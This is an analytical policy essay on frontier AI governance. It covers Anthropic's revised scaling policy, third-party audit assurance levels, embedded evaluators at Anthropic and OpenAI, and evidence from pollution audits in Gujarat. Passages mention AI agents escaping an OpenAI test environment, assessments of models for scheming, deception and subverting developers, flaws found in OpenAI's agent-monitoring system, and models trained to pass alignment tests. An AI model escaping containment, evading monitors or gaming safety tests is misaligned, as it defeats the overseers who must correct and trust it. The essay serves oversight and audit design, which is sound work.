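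The main reason Anthropic gives is that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not call them safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous either. By the time a long laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the planned safeguards were more than any single company could achieve.

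In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund report another argument for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very costly pause, so the company had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. This is the best argument for the change, because the old policy relied on honest measurements by a company that stood to lose money from the results.

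Most critics object more to the broken promise than to the new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it quietly later, but that people had relied on this one when deciding how far to trust and support the company. He quotes an Anthropic researcher who had told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but still wants the company held to account for having made the commitment. Anthropic's defence that it always described the policy as open to revision is accurate, but it doesn't explain why its staff described the commitment so much more firmly.

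Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it, partly because Anthropic added new disclosures. Every three to six months, it will publish a risk report on its public models and the riskier ones it uses internally, including its reasons for going ahead. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting, and that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework".

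The early record supports the second worry. Within six weeks Anthropic announced that it had met two of its roadmap goals, launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report, both of which it could hardly fail to meet. Anthropic had to get an outside review of a risk report only if it judged that a model was highly capable and that the report was significantly redacted. In April it also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to ask for a review. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps the February position on acting alone.

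The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Yet OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026, after it had weakened its pledge. A serious incident influenced that decision more than anything the company had published.

A common rule could restore part of what Anthropic withdrew. The company still promises to match its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that all of them can contain the risk. A standards body that checked every developer could supply that evidence. The evidence must cover every company that has a highly capable model or will soon have one, so a body with three members couldn't supply it.

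### Why precise promises are risky to make

A rule that developers must publish a framework and obey it can penalize specific promises. Suppose one developer promises 200 hours of expert red teaming for each danger and does 180, while another promises "appropriate" red teaming and does 40 hours. Only the first has broken the rule, although it did more than four times the work. Lawyers at both companies will recommend the second wording next time. Anthropic could report being three days late only because it had written down a deadline.

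Requiring minimum content would remove that advantage. For each listed danger, the rule could require the name of a test, a score, the action that follows and the person who decides. The federal minimum standards that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants come close to this. They would cover five dangers, including cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and each company would have to explain why its tests are sufficient, say when it will notify the authorities and name an officer responsible for the framework. A federal regulator would publish every framework in one catalogue. A clause in such a rule is too vague if nobody can think of a test result or event that would put the company in breach.

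If drafters took the minimum content from companies' own frameworks, companies could hardly call it impractical. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer adopting the best provision already published on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That developer would describe concrete threat scenarios, as Meta does, give a board committee the power to reverse a release decision, as OpenAI does, and commit to yearly outside audits, as G42 does. Some of these promises may be hard to keep. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the leading five, and such companies may never build a model that would require them to follow it.

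Rules about what a safety protocol must contain don't stop a developer from setting lenient thresholds. A developer that has to name a score can choose one that its next three models won't reach, and it would still get credit for a clear threshold under SaferAI's method. Someone other than the developer therefore has to set the thresholds, or at least be able to reject them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further and never let the public's margin of safety fall below the previous cycle's level, which would have ruled out the retreats of 2025 and 2026. But under its proposal, the regulator would also consider what the best companies had achieved when raising the minimum, so a developer that proved a stronger safeguard workable could be required to keep it permanently. Some developers would therefore keep quiet about what they could do, while those with safeguards that rivals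 would struggle to copy would welcome a requirement to use them.

Illinois lets a company publish a change to its safety framework up to 30 days after making it. A self-regulatory body could instead require 30 days' notice before a change, exempt changes that only strengthen the framework, and hold models already being tested to the older version. Anthropic's loosening of its security standard in May 2025 would then have applied only to later models. The rule would not have prevented version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which the company adopted before it had to choose between pausing and going ahead.

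The body could also require a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts with a reason for each change. The reasons would let outsiders distinguish corrections from weakened commitments, which they couldn't do with xAI's or Google's revisions. But explaining a change doesn't prevent weakening. Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length, and it was the largest weakening among these revisions. To maintain the minimum, the body would also need the power to reject changes.

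### Checking what companies publish

The easiest way to check whether developers keep their promises is to archive their documents. Anthropic keeps old versions of its framework online and has published marked-up comparisons for several of them. Other developers might not, and any company can edit its own website. The standards body should therefore hold a dated copy of every framework, model report and incident report. An examiner could then compare each promise with the model reports issued while it was in force, and list any promised tests that the company had not reported.

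Readers can best check the tests a company did report against the testers' own accounts. The rule could entitle each outside tester to publish a short statement on the same day as the model report, giving the version it tested, how long it had access and what it found. If a company reported three weeks of outside testing and the tester reported five working days, readers would see the discrepancy. The statement should also list the tester's financial ties to the company, which the Future of Life Institute now asks about in its survey, because a tester that gets most of its income from the company may not want to contradict it.

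Neither check finds a bad result that a company never disclosed to anyone. Employees may be the only people who know about such a result, so the rule needs a safe way for them to report it. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. They can go to a board member if the complaint concerns the officer in charge of the policy. The board hears about these reports every quarter. The company also promises not to retaliate or use contracts that stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

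Stelling and colleagues scored developers' promises to protect staff who speak up, giving Anthropic and G42 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, OpenAI 25%, and most of the rest 10% or below. Written policies can mislead, however. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticising it.

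All these channels lead back to the employer. Employees of member companies should be able to report directly to the standards body, which would need a duty to keep their names secret and the power to act on their reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed letting a whistleblower's report or a safety incident trigger a special government examination. A self-regulatory body could use the same triggers for its own examinations, but staff might hesitate to confide in it if their chief executive sat on its board.

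## Third-party audits and what the first outside assessments show

An auditor with access to a developer's internal records can look for bad results the company never published, without waiting for an employee to report them. But companies and legislators use the word "audit" for several kinds of work, and a rule that required only "a third-party audit" would let each developer choose the easiest kind.

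### Model tests, compliance audits and adequacy audits

A developer's framework might require stricter filters for any model that scores above 60% on a test of virology skill. A model test produces the score. A compliance audit checks that the company switched on the stricter filters before release, by reading decision records and interviewing staff. An adequacy audit judges whether 60% was a sensible threshold and whether the filters would stop a capable attacker. Illinois's yearly audit, required from 2028, will check compliance but not adequacy.

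Much outside work is still model testing. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who build and use them, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* dates the results to 9 July 2026 and lists the subjects as strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. That same week, agents running partly on GPT-5.6 Sol were escaping from an OpenAI test environment. Testing the model's tendencies could not have revealed that staff had investigated an alert about those agents in June and let them continue.

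Apollo Research accepts the point. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version miss dangers that arise while staff use a model internally. They also miss dangers that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo has a stake in this because it wants deeper access for itself, but OpenAI's own account of the break-in supports the argument.

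METR, the nonprofit whose staff helped investigate that break-in, has come closer to a compliance audit. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found that they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. After looking at METR's later findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research, according to a quote in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A company can therefore pose little risk and still have crossed a threshold in its own rules, and a single overall verdict from an auditor would hide one of those two findings.

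### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), defines an audit as covering both compliance and adequacy. An auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Skilled testing through the public chat window does not qualify. Miles Brundage led the paper, which has 48 contributors. Some of them work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later chose as assessors, so the paper partly sets the terms for its contributors' own work.

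| Level | Duration | Main access | Example of a conclusion | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
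| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; full safety arguments; samples of logs; computing records; staff interviews | Auditors reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release gate for this model | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
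| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | The company obeyed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says about itself. At AAL-2 the auditor relies on direct evidence but assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone and that the sampled areas resemble the rest. At AAL-3 the auditor largely stops assuming that the company isn't deceiving anyone. AAL-4 is for parties who would expect each other to cheat, and the paper suggests that a safety agreement between the United States and China might need it.

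The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for every developer of frontier AI, defined as systems no more than a year behind the best. It sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading developers, such as any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best at the time. The higher levels were not feasible in January. The paper's rough estimate was that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if investment began soon.

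Cost is a small part of the difficulty, since an audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.01% of the revenue of a developer with $50 billion in sales. It is harder to ensure that the auditor sees everything relevant, because an auditor can study every document a company hands over and still not know what it withheld. The costs and dates are also rough estimates, and no one has yet shown that two auditors working at the same level would reach the same conclusion. Even so, a rule requiring "a yearly audit at AAL-2" would be much more specific than one requiring "a yearly audit".

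### Why the whole company is in scope

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors assess the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. It calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways to make one, two of which occurred in the Hugging Face case.

An auditor who examines only the model on sale might miss a riskier one inside the company, such as OpenAI's unreleased research model. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, as OpenAI's offline agents and its package service were.

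The other two errors involve later changes to the system and theft of the model. A company can alter a filter, a tool or its standing instructions after the audit, so customers no longer use the system that was audited. It can also fail to secure its stored models, even if its public product is well protected, and a thief can then run a stolen copy without any of the safeguards the auditor approved.

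The paper therefore proposes that lead auditors study computing hardware and governance as well as models. Unexplained chip use might indicate an undisclosed training run. Governance records show who can stop a test or release, and whether anyone has. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. It would leave out broad social effects like job losses, which no audit of one company could settle.

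As the scope of an audit widens, auditors cannot examine each risk as thoroughly unless their team grows too.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have offices, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

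METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. The company may also share architecture details after an internal review if the stakes justify it.

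METR's most substantial findings from inside Anthropic come from a separate study that began earlier. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

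Outsiders could not have produced METR's estimate from public models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published with an earlier model because it included unreleased models. METR gave little weight to informal staff polls in which some employees estimated that they worked up to 12 times faster.

Readers can check much less of this than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish,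 who acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot". He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but the episode is only a weak test of the no-veto promise. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a report that its products were improving twice as fast was unlikely to alarm investors. A finding that one of its main safeguards had failed would test the promise better.

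The access given to the six embedded staff fits AAL-2 and in some respects exceeds it. It falls short of AAL-3 because some areas are closed, METR can't freely choose what to examine, and there is only one auditor and no accreditation. The eleven-week study also approached AAL-2, but only on a single question about the speed of research. The levels describe how sure the auditor can be, but not how much of the reasoning the public can follow, which is little in the case of this heavily redacted study.

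Anthropic gives other outside evaluators less freedom. It has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. By the paper's standard, this review is an AAL-1 engagement at most, and a weak one if Anthropic ever withheld approval.

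### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's promise in September. OpenAI had already tried a small version. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the company from 21 July to 11 August. The two researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building, and found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

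The company received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not even reveal on their own authority where OpenAI had cut the text. In length and staffing this was an AAL-1 exercise, though with better access to internal code than AAL-1 requires. It still found flaws, which suggests that a few weeks inside a company can be worth more than a longer time outside. (A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems also found several new weaknesses, according to METR.)

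On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the clearest. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will assess four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers;
- strong tests do not provoke subversion;
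- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the company could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are unusually good material for an audit, because evidence could show that any of them was false.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. The tightest restriction is that Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

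Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes were very narrow. She said that only two assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

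The rule about unapproved employees is the most damaging of these limits. An employee who has seen a safety failure and fears retaliation will not talk to an assessor who must first tell the employer. Anthropic's arrangement looks better here because its staff may approach METR's team freely.

The scopes of the other three agreements come from ITPro, and the placings on the AAL scale follow from those scopes.

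| Assessor at OpenAI | Scope | Nearest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | AAL-2, for its four claims only | Months of direct evidence from training, testing and internal use, but little on how the company makes decisions |
| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Access to an important run in progress, but not to the company as a whole |
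| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests after training miss or could improve | AAL-1, or AAL-2 if it reruns the tests | A check on the company's methods, limited to one stage |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | None yet | Very deep technical access, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience and there is no stated claim to verify |

Goodfire's case shows that deep access alone doesn't make an audit. Its work may do more for safety than any of the other three, because OpenAI could use it to repair a model during training. But an assessor that helps build a system shouldn't later certify it.

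None of the four assessors had published findings from these agreements when OpenAI announced them. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end around the middle of March 2027. Accounts of the agreements don't mention who pays the assessors. OpenAI could meet the White House Accord's deadline for hiring an external auditor with four narrow assessments, even if nobody assesses the company as a whole.

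### Terms that a common audit rule would have to settle

OpenAI's published principles for outside evaluation describe independent laboratory work as open-ended testing, in which outside teams use their own methods to reach their own conclusions about a particular risk. OpenAI has given evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, evaluators tested long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Together with the disclosures that OpenAI recommends for red-team results, these principles are sound for testing a model. But the principles let OpenAI choose the evaluators and what they test, and most of an audit rule would have to deal with those choices.

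The rule would first set the standard that auditors apply. That standard could build on the company's own framework and the law, but *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that existing regulations contain few substantive standards. A self-regulatory body could add requirements that auditors can check, such as for logged red-team hours, days of tester access and categories of safety spending. The auditor would report separately on whether the company followed its rules and whether those rules were adequate, so that a company couldn't use its compliance to obscure weak rules.

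*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes certifying auditors at several grades, with specialist endorsements for subjects such as biosecurity, and making a lead auditor responsible for the work of every subcontractor. It also proposes a nonprofit body that would set auditors' standards, inspect their work and revoke credentials when necessary. The government would approve the standards, and many of the body's board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. If the planned Standards Authority certified auditors with no agency overseeing it, the companies would be deciding who was fit to audit them.

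The rule could copy the best access terms already in use, including Anthropic's near-employee access and Apollo's access to training records. It could also include private interviews, which METR asked developers for in October. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor assume the worst, as financial auditors can. That would discourage secrecy without forcing a company to hand over everything.

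How often auditors return should depend on what they are checking. The paper suggests yearly or half-yearly reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of settings that change daily. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the conditions it was based on changed. Otherwise, a January audit of a company's test environments would still look valid in July, even if the company had since started running far more capable agents in them.

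Publication terms need the most detail, because developers fought hardest over them. Reuters reported in October, the week before the METR announcement, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A rule could give the full report to the company's board and the supervising body, and require a public summary that the auditor certifies as fair. It could list the permitted grounds for redaction in advance, let the auditor identify every conclusion that rests on redacted evidence, and send disputes to an arbitrator. The EU Code lets companies delay the publication of independent evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days, which would be a sensible limit for audit reports too.

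Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small industry. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, making fees independent of the result, and requiring a waiting period for people who move between auditor and developer. It also reports that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An AI auditor with six clients paying equal fees would get about 17% from each, which exceeds both limits, even if those six were all the frontier developers.

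Anthropic's partnership with Accenture shows the problem at a larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic pays Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, so its interest in a favorable result goes beyond the fee. A levy on all developers, paid into a fund that assigns the auditors, would remove the most direct pressure on them.

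### Objections to compulsory audits

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes the arrangement as a pilot but says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argues that a small team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and will miss whatever it doesn't reach. The scale of Anthropic's main internal platform supports his argument, with about 5,000 AI agents for each member of METR's team.

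Sampling helps only if auditors examine enough decisions. Suppose a company makes 200 safety decisions in a year and breaks its own rules in ten of them. An auditor who examines 20 at random has about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten. Examining 60 cuts that chance to about 3%. AI can speed up the reading, and METR used free tokens from Anthropic mostly for analysing data. But if auditors use the audited company's models to examine its records, a flaw in the models could affect the audit, so auditors should be able to use a rival's model or an open one.

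*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that training academics would add auditors faster than waiting for specialist firms to grow. In the meantime, a rule could require AAL-2 of a few leading companies and AAL-1 of the rest. If it required more audits than competent people can carry out, many would be signed off with little scrutiny.

Developers worry more about leaks. An evaluator could carry training methods to a rival, or a hacker could steal them from the evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key for public models and ran up charges. In May, others probed its public infrastructure and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and has spent more on security since.

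Company-issued computers and on-site work reduce this risk. So does Anthropic's rule that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. But this separation can make it harder to compare developers, a drawback its supporters seldom mention. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts such comparison among the main benefits of outside auditors, and METR now has teams at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the teams can't talk to each other, neither can tell its host company that the other has already solved a problem. A supervising body that received both full reports could make the comparison.

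Any audit that uses a checklist risks becoming box-ticking, as does a red team that runs a fixed list of attacks. The best protection is to let auditors change their scope and methods when something looks wrong. METR's work on Anthropic's reports went beyond a checklist. To review the automated research section of the February 2026 report, METR read five passages missing from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) published both its original review and an update that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. Keeping both versions lets readers see what the company changed after an outsider objected.

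The most serious objection to third-party audits comes from inside the profession: there is no agreed standard for them. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the terms "verifying" and "auditing" imply more than the science can support. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a company may have trained its model to do well on the existing alignment tests. An auditor who certified a model as safe would then be presenting an expert guess as a measurement.

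Cotra proposes publishing the evidence itself so that other researchers can debate it and build standards from it. Redactions as extensive as Anthropic's in November make that harder. But the objection applies mainly to adequacy audits. Auditors can already determine whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether its monitors cover every agent, and whether anyone overrode an alert. A rule could require those checks now and have auditors present any judgment of overall risk as an opinion, with their reasons and the range of uncertainty.

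METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. METR reported that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redaction mattered to its conclusions. This pilot applied one process to four rival companies, which is a more useful start on a common standard than four separate contracts.

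### Checking the auditors

A standards body can check an audit the way it would check a red team's work, by having a second accredited team repeat a random sample. The second team would need the same access and would have to answer the same question.

Two audit teams could disagree without either being careless. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on which reasonable method of analysis it used, and was 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. A second auditor could make other choices and report half the speed-up. A repeat audit should therefore compare the teams' methods as well as their conclusions, and focus on facts that both teams could establish, such as whether a promised test took place.

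To make that possible, auditors would have to write down their questions, measures and standards of evidence before seeing the results. They would publish their methods unless doing so would help a company game the next audit, and they could keep private test questions secret. The standards body would receive a log of who read which documents and when, so it could spot an auditor that signed off on a 400-page safety case after one afternoon.

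Auditor liability is harder to set. An auditor with a $1 million fee and a one-in-500 chance of a $1 billion claim faces an expected loss of $2 million, twice its fee. It would refuse the riskiest clients, which most need auditing. But with full immunity, a careless auditor would lose nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes protecting auditors from lawsuits over their findings only if they follow recognised practice in good faith. The developer would remain responsible for its own product. A named lead auditor would sign the report, and the standards body could withdraw that person's accreditation for concealing a finding.

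## What other industries show about paid auditors and self-regulators

Outside assessors have published too few reports on frontier developers to show whether auditors stay honest when the companies they examine choose and pay them. Other industries have relied on paid auditors and self-regulators for decades, and the best evidence comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in India.

### A trial of pollution audits in Gujarat

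*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution control board of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the board. The plant picks the auditor and pays the fee.

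The scheme had many of the safeguards now proposed for AI auditors. The board certified auditors and could withdraw certification for false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm had to give up a client after three years. Plants shopped for lenient, cheap reports anyway. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had never taken.

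The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
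- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system. The table compares the two groups.

| Measure | Plant chose and paid | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
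| Colleges' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over true compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges' measurements showed that only 41% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked in both groups were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a reformed plant than at an unreformed one, so the same firms reported more honestly when their incentives changed.

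About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants' average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that difference is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Much of the gap came from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board saving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

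### Which part of the reform worked

The trial can't separate the effects of the four changes because every reformed plant got all of them, and 473 plants were too few to test each change on its own.

The accuracy payments began a year after the rest of the reform, which gives some indication of their effect. At the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, after falling through the first year. But the researchers also reassigned auditors each year, and before the payments began they showed each auditor how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings. The new assignments or the feedback could explain part of the jump.

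The evidence for the re-checks is weaker. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-checked one of their clients. Higher pay alone probably didn't make auditors honest, since firms that earned it still misreported at unreformed plants.

Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to work best together. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone re-checks the readings. A randomly assigned auditor still has a reason to skip sampling if the fee doesn't cover its cost. Without re-checks, an auditor can keep a generous fee and make up the numbers.

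### What this means for AI auditors

Illinois's AI audit law forbids fees that depend on the findings but lets each developer hire its own auditor. Gujarat's experience suggests that this leaves the main incentive for leniency in place, because auditors still want to be hired the next year. AI auditors may care more about their scientific reputations than Gujarat's did, and journalists watch them more closely. But these protections will weaken if compulsory audits lead dozens of firms to compete on price.

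An unusually low price would be a useful warning sign. If a limited audit costs at least $300,000 to do properly, a standards body should ask how an auditor did one for $50,000.

Random re-checks need adjusting for AI because there are so few developers. An auditor with 15 plants, each with a one-in-five chance of a re-check, has about a 96% chance of at least one re-check. An AI auditor with two clients has only a 36% chance. To maintain the deterrent, a standards body could re-check a fifth of the findings in every audit, instead of a fifth of the audits, and choose those findings after the auditor has filed the report.

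The re-checks also worked because two people measuring the same chimney with the same equipment get nearly the same reading. AI auditors can agree that closely only on matters of fact, such as whether a promised test took place. Payments for accuracy should therefore depend only on those findings. Otherwise, auditors would earn more by guessing what the second team would say.

Plants cleaned up because the pollution board could act on an accurate report. In the year before the trial, it had cut off electricity or water to about one plant in ten. The planned Standards Authority for frontier AI has announced no comparable power, so honest audits under it might change developers' behaviour much less.

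### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

The American chemical industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Each company chose its own goals, assessed its own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

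This resembles the way frontier developers now write and judge their own safety frameworks. One code told members to keep reducing waste, and a company could comply by using less office paper. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

King and Lenox studied toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount predicted from its size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences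 between companies. King and Lenox are confident only that membership did not speed up improvement.

The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and non-members improved faster after Responsible Care began. The programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to companies outside it. Another explanation is that membership hid poor performers, since outsiders could not tell careful members from careless ones. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified weaknesses in the programme as a form of collective action.

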